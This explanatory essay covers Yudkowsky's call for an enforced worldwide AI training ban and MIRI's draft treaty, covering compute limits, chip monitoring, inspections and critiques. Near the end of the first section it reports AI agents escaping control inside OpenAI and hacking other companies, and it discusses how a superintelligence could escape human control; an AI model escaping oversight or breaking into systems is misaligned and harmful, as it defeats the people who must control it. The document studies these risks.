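# Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI and the call for nuclear-style nonproliferation of AI

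## What did Yudkowsky ask governments to do?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence who has warned for some twenty years that machines much smarter than people could kill everyone. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI (2025) says it worked mainly on technical research into building such machines safely from 2000 to about 2022, and has since turned to warning about the race to build them. Yudkowsky also founded LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. The EA Forum is a similar site for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Much of the argument over his proposals took place on these two forums, where people disagree sharply.

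On 29 March 2023 Yudkowsky published an article in TIME that asked governments to ban large AI training runs everywhere, with no end date, and to back the ban with force. An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model does. Engineers write a fairly short program that adjusts the weights again and again until the model performs well. This computation is called a training run. The largest runs occupy datacenters full of specialised chips (GPUs) for weeks or months. Researchers measure a run's size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can use the model without repeating the training. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

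The other half of the comparison is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. It lets the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons, but they promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty does not bind states outside it, such as India, Pakistan and Israel, which have never joined.

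### The article in TIME

An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had just asked AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought this was better than nothing but declined to sign. The letter focused on AI that competes with humans, while he thought the danger begins once a system is smarter than its makers. He wrote in TIME that nobody can calculate in advance when that will happen, and that a lab could pass that point without noticing. He also thought six months was too short. It had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to GPT-4, and he guessed that making a superintelligence safe, in the minimal sense of not killing everyone, could take at least half as long.

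Yudkowsky's main argument is that people cannot learn to control superintelligence by trial and error, the way engineers learn from a collapsed bridge. He thinks that by default it would not care about people, since nobody yet knows how to make it care. It would not stay confined to computers, because laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences sent by email. If it turned against its makers, they would lose, and nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. The methods for controlling it would therefore have to work the first time, in a field he considered far sloppier than bridge-building.

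In the LessWrong thread on Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader objected that no existing argument is rigorous enough to support "everyone will die" without some statement of uncertainty. That complaint about the wording seems fair, but even a weaker version of the premise explains why Yudkowsky asked for so much. A temporary pause gives no protection after it expires, and a ban in one country leaves the same work legal elsewhere. Yudkowsky added that many researchers shared his fears but kept working because they expected others to carry on without them, a problem only governments could solve.

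Yudkowsky asked for a worldwide, indefinite moratorium on new large training runs that would bind governments and militaries as well as companies. He also wanted existing large GPU clusters shut down. He said he might allow one exemption, for systems that learn only biology, are not trained on text from the internet and stop short of talking or planning, but that he would drop it immediately if it complicated matters.

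Yudkowsky also asked for a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. The ceiling would come down over the years because researchers keep finding methods that reach the same capability with less computation. If better methods halved the computation needed every year, for example, a ceiling of 100 units would have to drop to 50 after one year, 25 after two and about a tenth of a unit after ten to keep the same capability out of reach. The ban would therefore have to cover smaller and smaller machines. To enforce the ceiling, governments would track every GPU sold and reach immediate agreements to stop the work from moving abroad.

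In the passage most people remember, Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He also wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would run some risk of one to stop large training runs.

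These proposals have recognisable elements of nuclear arms control, with GPUs in place of uranium, but Yudkowsky did not call them nonproliferation. The word appears only in a 31 March addendum to the original article, where he uses it to concede a difference. Most international agreements, including those on nuclear non-proliferation, bind only their signatories. He wanted an alliance ready to strike a country that had never signed, a step he called extraordinary.

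Yudkowsky's proposal also differs from the NPT in exempting no country, whereas the treaty lets five states keep their nuclear arsenals. He would exempt the United States least of all, because China would have to see that the US was not seeking an advantage. He allows no exemptions because he believes a superintelligence would kill its owner as well as its owner's enemies, while a state can reasonably want to be the one that holds a nuclear weapon because it threatens its enemies.

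Yudkowsky did not expect any government to agree. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that a year earlier Yudkowsky had announced, in an ostensible April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". His article nonetheless came up at a White House press briefing. One EA Forum user asked four friends who had nothing to do with AI what they thought of it. One thought it sensible to slow development drastically. Another also wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought.

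### The dispute over airstrikes

On the EA Forum, David Mathers took the passage as a call for governments to commit in advance to military strikes, even against nuclear powers. He thought it was high time to heed the warnings against doing wild things just because a quick expected-value calculation favours them. Others defended the passage as describing ordinary treaty enforcement. One argued that a state that stayed out of the Biological Weapons Convention and then flagrantly built such weapons might well face military action after diplomacy and sanctions had failed, and that a rogue datacenter would be no different.

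Commenters in the LessWrong thread on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* had a similar debate about whether this was a "call for violence". One said no, because treaties with clear boundaries make shooting less likely. Another replied that bombing a country that never signed imposes one side's will rather than enforcing an agreement. A third pointed out that states have rarely used force over the NPT, that the legality of those cases is doubtful, and that nobody had seriously proposed risking a nuclear exchange over a treaty violation. Yudkowsky concedes much of this in his addendum, and he never claimed that conventional diplomacy would be enough.

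As a precedent, Yudkowsky cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor. He argued that without it, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. An EA Forum commenter added Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria and noted that neither attack had led to war. A user called Jason replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a non-nuclear one, and that nobody was suggesting bombing Russia. This objection is hard to answer, because people feared strikes on a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and neither Iraq nor Syria could. Historians also still disagree about whether the 1981 raid slowed Iraq's nuclear programme or drove it into secrecy.

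The angriest critic on the forum wrote that repeatedly bombing Chinese datacenters would be suicidal. This commenter called the plan "absolutely insane" for anyone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe below 20%, but granted that it would make sense to somebody who puts it above 99%. A LessWrong reader whose own estimate was about 1% similarly said that the proposals are deranged at 1% and that everybody should support them at 50%. Some arithmetic shows that the probability of doom doesn't settle the matter, though both commenters treat it as if it does.

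Suppose, for illustration, that a nuclear war would kill half of humanity and that a policy of threatening airstrikes adds 2 percentage points to the chance of one. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 of humanity, or about 80 million people out of 8 billion. If we count only people now alive, a 1-point risk of extinction carries the same expected loss, so the policy is worth it only if it cuts extinction risk by more than 1 point. That means *p* × *e* > 0.01, where *p* is the chance of extinction without the policy and *e* is the share of that chance the policy removes. If the threat adds 20 points of war risk instead of 2, *p* × *e* has to exceed 0.10.

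| Chance of extinction without the policy | Share the policy must remove if it adds 2 points of war risk | Share it must remove if it adds 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | more than 1% | more than 10% |
| 50% | more than 2% | more than 20% |
| 20% | more than 5% | more than 50% |
| 1% | all of it, to break even | impossible |

If the chance of doom is 20%, the top of the angry critic's range, the threat needs to remove only a twentieth of the danger to offset 2 added points of war risk. Anyone who calls the plan insane at that level must think that the war risk is far higher or that the threat would barely work. The critic clearly thought the first. Even if *p* is 99%, the policy does more harm than good if the target state hides its datacenter and carries on, so that *e* is only 0.5%. It then gains half a point of safety but loses a full point. The calculation leaves out the loss of all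 future generations in an extinction, which counts in favour of the policy. It also leaves out years of delay to life-extending medicine, which the LessWrong reader at 1% listed against it.

In the same addendum to the TIME article, Yudkowsky argued that the risk of war depends on how clearly states say what would make them use force, and he blamed both world wars on countries failing to do so. If a government believes the threat, it doesn't build the datacenter and nobody has to bomb it. Unlike his critic, he gave an example in which Britain, the United States and China all fear the technology and Russia is the holdout. A threat from that coalition is much more credible than one from the United States alone, though the article's phrase "a country outside the agreement" would also cover China if it refused to join.

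Yudkowsky denied having proposed nuclear strikes. He would accept the risk that the other side might answer a conventional strike with nuclear weapons, but he still supported the taboo against using them first. A LessWrong reader later found an earlier spoken remark in which he had imagined a treaty with some role for nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky said he had been speaking off the cuff, withdrew the remark and apologised.

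### Lawful and unlawful force

Some readers in 2023 quoted the airstrike line as a call for "violence", a word Yudkowsky objected to. He wrote in an addendum of 30 March that every law ultimately rests on force, since people who defy it go to jail, and that an effective treaty may mean sanctions or war. He thought it more honest to admit this than to hide it. But he still distinguishes lawful force from unlawful force, even where the law is bad. For example, he considers restrictive housing rules wrong but does not think anyone may shoot the city councillor who enforces them.

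He returned to the subject in April 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) distinguishes lawful force from private force more exactly. It argues that lawful force is predictable and avoidable when a state works well. Such force comes from a short list of sources whose rules people can learn, so a person who pays their taxes knows that nobody will shoot them over taxes. People have no such assurance about force from private individuals.

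By Yudkowsky's account, critics made two arguments after the attack. Some called any criticism of AI "stochastic terrorism" because an unstable listener would eventually act on it. Others said that anyone who truly believed AI would cause human extinction would have to approve of violence. He replied to the first group that a movement's leaders have a duty to call publicly for peaceful conduct, which he and others had done, and that a society cannot let its least stable listener decide what people may discuss.

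His practical reply to the second group is that violence against a person or a company would not stop superintelligence, because the work would continue elsewhere. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If one company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips. Blocking a single coal plant leaves the world slightly cooler, but stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, because it would only delay the same outcome a little. He concludes that only a worldwide ban would change the outcome, and that only states can impose one.

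The reasoning follows from its premises, but it made some LessWrong readers uneasy because "it wouldn't work" is a weaker objection to murder than "it is wrong". Another reader, commenting on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, questioned equating predictable force with the state, because some states behave capriciously. Yudkowsky also claims that nonviolent movements succeed more often. A commenter who had reviewed the research on protest was 90% confident that peaceful protest works and 80% confident that violent protest doesn't. Someone else suspected publication bias, since few academics would want to publish the opposite result.

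In this essay Yudkowsky also openly compares AI to nuclear weapons. He writes that people in the 1940s and 1950s wrongly feared that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from building the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against proliferation despite hating each other. He wants similar cooperation on AI, and points to a draft treaty from MIRI that would gather the specialised chips into a limited number of supervised datacenters. His example of a violator is now North Korea, which he says has around 50 nuclear bombs. If it built an unmonitored datacenter with stolen chips, he thinks the United States and China should threaten to destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but he would go ahead despite the risk.

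He had also become a little less pessimistic about politicians. When the backers of a proposed American ban on new datacenters asked for his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence can kill people just as easily from a datacenter abroad. They later added a clause against exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules, and he was amazed that his words might have influenced them.

His view of the danger has not softened. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that any superintelligence built with something like current methods would kill everyone, wherever it was built. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* reports that he compares the certainty of this to the laws of physics. On 16 September 2026, the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) reviewed the year's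 events in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. Their list includes an Anthropic model that could hack at the level of a nation-state, and AI agents that got loose inside OpenAI in May and were breaking into other companies by July.

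## What would MIRI's proposed treaty forbid, and how would it be checked?

In TIME, Yudkowsky described what governments should ban, but he left most of the details of how a ban would work to others. MIRI's Technical Governance Team has since worked on those details, first in a research agenda in May 2025 and then in a draft treaty that November.

### Four ways governments might respond

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher list about 400 open questions under four scenarios. They favour the scenario they call Off Switch and Halt. The Off Switch is the legal, technical and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI work worldwide, and the Halt is the stop itself, which might last decades. They want a Halt but see too little political will for one, so they mainly ask states to build the Off Switch now and keep the option open.

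In the US National Project, the American government takes charge of the country's AI development, races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI everywhere else. Light-Touch is roughly today's arrangement, in which private companies lead and governments mostly leave them alone. In Threat of Sabotage, rival powers keep AI weak by threatening to wreck each other's projects. The agenda rates all four scenarios on the risks its authors most want to avoid, including "bad lock-in", meaning a lasting global dictatorship or something similar.

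| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgement and follow mainly from how they describe each scenario. The Halt's low scores are therefore based on the assumption that countries actually stop. They list "difficult to implement" among the Halt's drawbacks, but the table has no column for the chance that it fails.

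Their preference is based mostly on the risk of losing control of AI. Like Yudkowsky, they think making a superintelligence safe may take decades, so a plan that builds one soon is likely to end in disaster even if everything else goes well. The National Project would also have to stay ahead of China, prevent theft of its models, avoid a war and turn its lead into lasting control without becoming a tyranny. They argue that a rushed project will solve only the easiest safety problems, because it takes time even to notice the others. Under Light-Touch, they expect foreign states to steal the companies' models, and they doubt that defences can keep up with threats such as engineered pathogens. They also doubt that governments will leave companies alone once AI becomes important to the military.

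### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The idea behind Threat of Sabotage comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025), which calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A country close to building a superintelligence would endanger every other country if it lost control of the system, and would have them at its mercy if it kept control. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and a government that expects this has little reason to start one.

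Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible attacks. It begins with spying, followed by covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with the weights or training data, or hackers spoil a training run. Open cyberattacks on a datacentre's cooling or power supply come next, then physical attacks on the building, and finally threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. They think this standoff already exists by default. Nobody can currently defend a datacentre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

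The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. The comparison is loose because MAD relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM, states threaten to break a project before it succeeds, which is closer to Israel's raid on Osirak. A better parallel is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly want states to agree not to fortify their datacentres.

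*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that MAIM invites military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only missile threats would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Barnett and Scher argue that a project's defences would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough to let rival governments spy on it and sabotage it. They add that the victim learns from each attack how to block the next one. States could make the arrangement more stable by allowing more monitoring and dismantling some datacentres, but it would then look much like an Off Switch.

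Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail. Armies want the capabilities, such as hacking, that are supposed to trigger the pause. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of working in secret, and without a threat of force, some states would break their word. MIRI's draft treaty provides for both verification and force, which answers much of this criticism. But it can't stop armies from wanting powerful AI, so it still depends on leaders coming to believe that a superintelligence would destroy its owner too.

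### Who would run the agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, each with a commentary and historical precedents. They model Article I on the first article of the NPT, in which the nuclear powers promise not to pass their weapons to anyone else or help others make them. The AI version goes further by having each member promise not to build superintelligence, not to let anyone on its territory work towards it, and to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent it elsewhere.

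The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would employ the specialists, keep the records and propose changes to the technical limits. In an emergency, its director-general could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Either country could veto the Technical Body's decisions.

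Scher and colleagues compare the Council to the board of governors that oversees IAEA inspections. That board has 35 member states and can outvote any one of them, so the two-country veto is more like the Soviet-American missile treaties, in which each side checked the other. Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, needs special treatment because of its disputed status. It never joined the NPT in its own right but accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest doing the same for the AI treaty.

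### Limits on training

The treaty would limit the amount of computation, because nobody can reliably predict an AI system's capabilities before training it. Its authors would rather limit the capabilities themselves. The treaty covers any cluster of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, so the table shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach each limit.

| Limit | Rule above it | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
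|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Training needs approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on post-training | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training | 2 years |

One H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second, so sixteen running at full capacity perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, 10²² operations take roughly 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and ten times as many operations take ten times as long. Real chips rarely run at full capacity, but Scher and colleagues reach the same figures by assuming half capacity at a lower numerical precision, which doubles the chip's speed.

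Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without permission. To use more, a laboratory would have to give the Technical Body its code, its training data and an estimate of the computation needed. American and Chinese on-site inspectors would check that the laboratory used only methods from an approved list, and both would have to agree in writing before training began. The Technical Body could pause the run if the model began to show worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

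The upper limit is low, to leave a margin for improvements in training methods. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the maximum. The treaty limits post-training separately because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many have open weights, so governments can't recall them but could still stop anyone from making large changes to them.

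MIRI cites the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for numerical limits. But an explosion's yield directly measures its destructive power, while FLOP is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so the AI limits would need revising in a way that the 150-kiloton cap did not.

### Finding the chips and watching them

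Under Article V, every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Owners would keep their chips, and large datacentres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move them to a shared site and use them remotely. Governments would have 120 days to register the clusters and would need approval to move chips afterwards. The precedent is START I, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union disclosed where their strategic weapons were and let inspectors check.

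The treaty would put new chips under supervision at the factory, which is easier because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Members could trade chips with each other under supervision but would normally refuse to sell them to non-members. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict exports of nuclear technology, works similarly.

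Inspectors would then have to check what the chips are doing, because the same hardware can train a new model or run an old one. Article VII allows cameras, permanent inspectors and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. The IAEA already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Under the treaty, inspectors could also repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Slower cables between chips would make training harder, since it needs far more communication between chips than running a finished model does. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

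Monitoring would have to be continuous. A datacentre with 100,000 H100s is easy to find, but it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, so monthly inspections would reveal little. Smaller clusters are slower but harder to find. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about 12 days, and one of 100 about four months. Scher and colleagues are unsure how easily authorities could find 1,000 chips, and they expect real difficulty below 100. This middle range looks like the weakest part of the chip rules, because such clusters are small enough to hide and still fast enough to break the ban within months. In their schedule, Scher and colleagues also assume that registering clusters as small as 16 chips would take until the second year, well past the 120-day deadline.

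Running existing models would remain legal, and the draft doesn't include a detailed system for policing what they do. In August 2025 its authors thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to help create superintelligence much faster. They warned that this would change if governments waited, and AI systems have since taken on a growing share of AI research.

### Why MIRI would restrict research too

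Limits on chips alone would soon stop working, because better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability. This is why Yudkowsky wanted the ceiling on training computation to fall over time. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed falls threefold each year. If that trend continued, a dangerous capability that took 10²⁴ FLOP on the day the agreement started would take about a third as much a year later.

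| Years after the start | Computation needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4.2 | 10²² | 7 days |

The last row comes from solving 3ᵗ = 100, which gives *t* ≈ 4.2. By then, anyone with 16 chips could legally train the dangerous model in a week without telling anybody.

Governments could respond by lowering the limits, but only for a few years. To keep the same margin of safety, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink threefold a year as well, from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. An H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, so the limit would reach ordinary computers one to two years later. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think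 it would be wrong to try.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A completely different approach to AI might need few specialised chips, which would make the chip rules largely irrelevant.

Article VIII would restrict research that could make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also cover research on better AI chips, better ways of making them, and methods for spreading training across many small sites. The Technical Body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

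To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. It cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone produced it, even in a private laboratory. American courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional. A gentler precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

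The research ban is harder to verify than the chip rules, and MIRI's researchers admit that a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed. An imperfect ban could still be useful. If it slowed gains in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to 1.3-fold a year, the computing needed to reach a given capability would take about 17 years to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP, instead of four. But if the ban failed, the chip limits would fail soon afterwards.

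### Inspections and the use of force

A member that suspected cheating could request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to an undeclared site. Once the Executive Council agreed, the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. No country would have to accept more than 20 such visits a year. This procedure comes mainly from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it also has a nuclear precedent. The IAEA requested a special inspection in North Korea after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium.

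Under the chemical weapons treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. MIRI's draft leaves out this useful feature and requires consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. The two countries would have to rely more on their own spies and satellites, which the agreement expressly protects from interference. Members would also have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and no employer could hold whistleblowers to a confidentiality agreement.

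Article XII covers how members would respond if someone continued prohibited AI development. They would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would agree not to retaliate. Article XII also applies to countries that never signed, as Yudkowsky had wanted in TIME.

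Most of the precedents involve Iran: UN sanctions, the Stuxnet cyberattack that wrecked uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes of June 2025. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a precedent shows that a measure is possible but not that it works. Their draft also lets a member attack without the Council's permission. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but because it acts by consensus, the United States and China would have little to fear from the review.

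Leaving the AI agreement would be harder than leaving the NPT, which requires only three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A country leaving the AI agreement would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its covered chips and chip-making equipment. It could still be targeted if it later tried to build superintelligence.

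### What it would cost, and when it would end

MIRI concedes that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, end the American lead in AI, risk leaks of sensitive information and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. It argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify these drawbacks. The proposal would reduce some of them by, for example, letting people keep using existing models and companies keep developing narrow ones. The American lead may also be small, since MIRI estimates that Chinese companies would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone.

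To prevent leaks, the draft treaty has inspectors read code and data under supervision, with a record of who saw what, and forbids them to take storage devices away. But another clause requires the Technical Body to pass everything it learns to the American and Chinese governments unfiltered. Companies in each country would have to assume that the other country's government could learn a good deal about their training methods.

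They respond to the concern about authoritarianism by arguing that the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. A treaty could at least divide power between countries and define the inspectors' authority narrowly. This argument is reasonable for readers who expect superintelligence soon. Anyone who thinks it is far off or impossible would be accepting surveillance of researchers to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen.

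The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has a years-long record of success and experts agree that its methods would work on a superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to develop the technology cautiously. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The treaty's articles include none of these conditions and leave major changes to the Executive Council. Because the Council needs consensus, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place after the other was ready to lift it. The country that was ready could then end its own obligations only by withdrawing.

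## Would nuclear-style control work for AI?

MIRI's draft borrows heavily from nuclear arms control, but some specialists in military technology think AI is too different for that to work. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, make this case in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and needs no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium. They add that countries gain from AI by degrees, whereas a country either has the bomb or doesn't. They wrote a few months before MIRI published its draft, in response to calls for an "IAEA for AI", but their objections apply to the draft too.

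### A technology with many uses

Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, while almost every industry has some use for AI. Horowitz and Kahn also stress that AI is not itself a weapon. It might help somebody build a weapon of mass destruction, but so might a physics degree, which isn't regulated like a weapon.

Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that AI has no physical dividing line between civil and military use for inspectors to monitor. A nuclear power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors can check for those two activities. The United States pursues nuclear energy deals with nearly 50 countries on this basis. An AI system that helps chemists find a new drug, however, could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

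MIRI's draft avoids this problem by limiting the computation used in training, whatever the model is for. Inspectors would have to tell whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one, which is easier than telling a peaceful model from a dangerous one. The comparison with physics degrees also leaves out MIRI's main fear, that an AI system will act against people on its own.

But states would give up more under a ban that ignores purpose. States that joined the NPT gave up a weapon and kept their reactors. Members of the AI agreement could keep running existing models, but they would give up better general-purpose ones, which their companies want as much as their armies do. Most of those policed would also be private firms. Companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two, by Klyman and Piliero's count. Scher and colleagues reply that governments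 already watch some industries this closely. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

### Are chips like enriched uranium?

Horowitz and Kahn call the nuclear regime an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. They accept that chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, but doubt that anyone can control them for long. Chinese companies may learn to make the best chips themselves, better algorithms reduce the need for them, and open models may be good enough for many military tasks.

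MIRI replies that very few companies can make AI chips. Scher and colleagues note that, besides the dominance of Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, only two or three factories probably support the TSMC process behind most AI chips. Two or three companies also dominate the market for the special memory these chips need. Klyman and Piliero reject most of the nuclear comparison but agree with MIRI on this point, because both bombs and large models need finite physical inputs.

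China's progress in chipmaking is a bigger problem for an embargo against China than for a treaty that includes it. MIRI's draft treaty would put Chinese factories under the same monitoring as everyone else's. Members could normally sell each other chips, which last only a few years, but the United States and China would both have to approve any sale of the machines that make them. Otherwise a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. But these rules would have to hold for decades, and other countries could learn to make chips in that time.

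The objection that chips can be smuggled is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100 chips into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total at about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

Epoch, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, estimated the total smuggled in two ways. The first starts with indictments and news reports, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that allegedly went missing or left legal supply chains. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales and gives about 700,000. The two results roughly agree, but the 90% range for the combined estimate is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because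 nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

More evidence has appeared since. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* cites trade figures for 2024 and 2025 in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In October 2026, American prosecutors charged the owner of a California company with using false paperwork and third countries to send China more than $300 million of servers, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). No court has tested the allegation yet.

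All of this smuggling happened under an embargo that China has no interest in enforcing. Epoch AI points out that reselling the chips is legal there. If China joined MIRI's agreement, its police would help close that market, so there would probably be less smuggling under the treaty than there has been under the embargo.

The chips already in China are still a problem. Scher and colleagues want to use sales records to check for secret government projects, because even a classified programme probably bought its chips through traceable channels. Smugglers use shell companies to break that trail. If inspectors found 99% of the 660,000 chips in Epoch's figure, the remaining 6,600 could reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under two days, provided somebody connected them in one cluster and ran them at full capacity. The danger depends on how many chips are hidden, so it doesn't help much that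 smuggled chips will make up a shrinking share of the world's total as sales grow. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

### The treaty would have to outperform the NPT

The NPT has 191 members, and Scher and colleagues note that it generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been. But India, Pakistan and Israel obtained nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. The world has survived these failures, but MIRI thinks it would not survive a similar one with AI. MIRI writes in its draft that a single superintelligence built by any non-signatory would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange.

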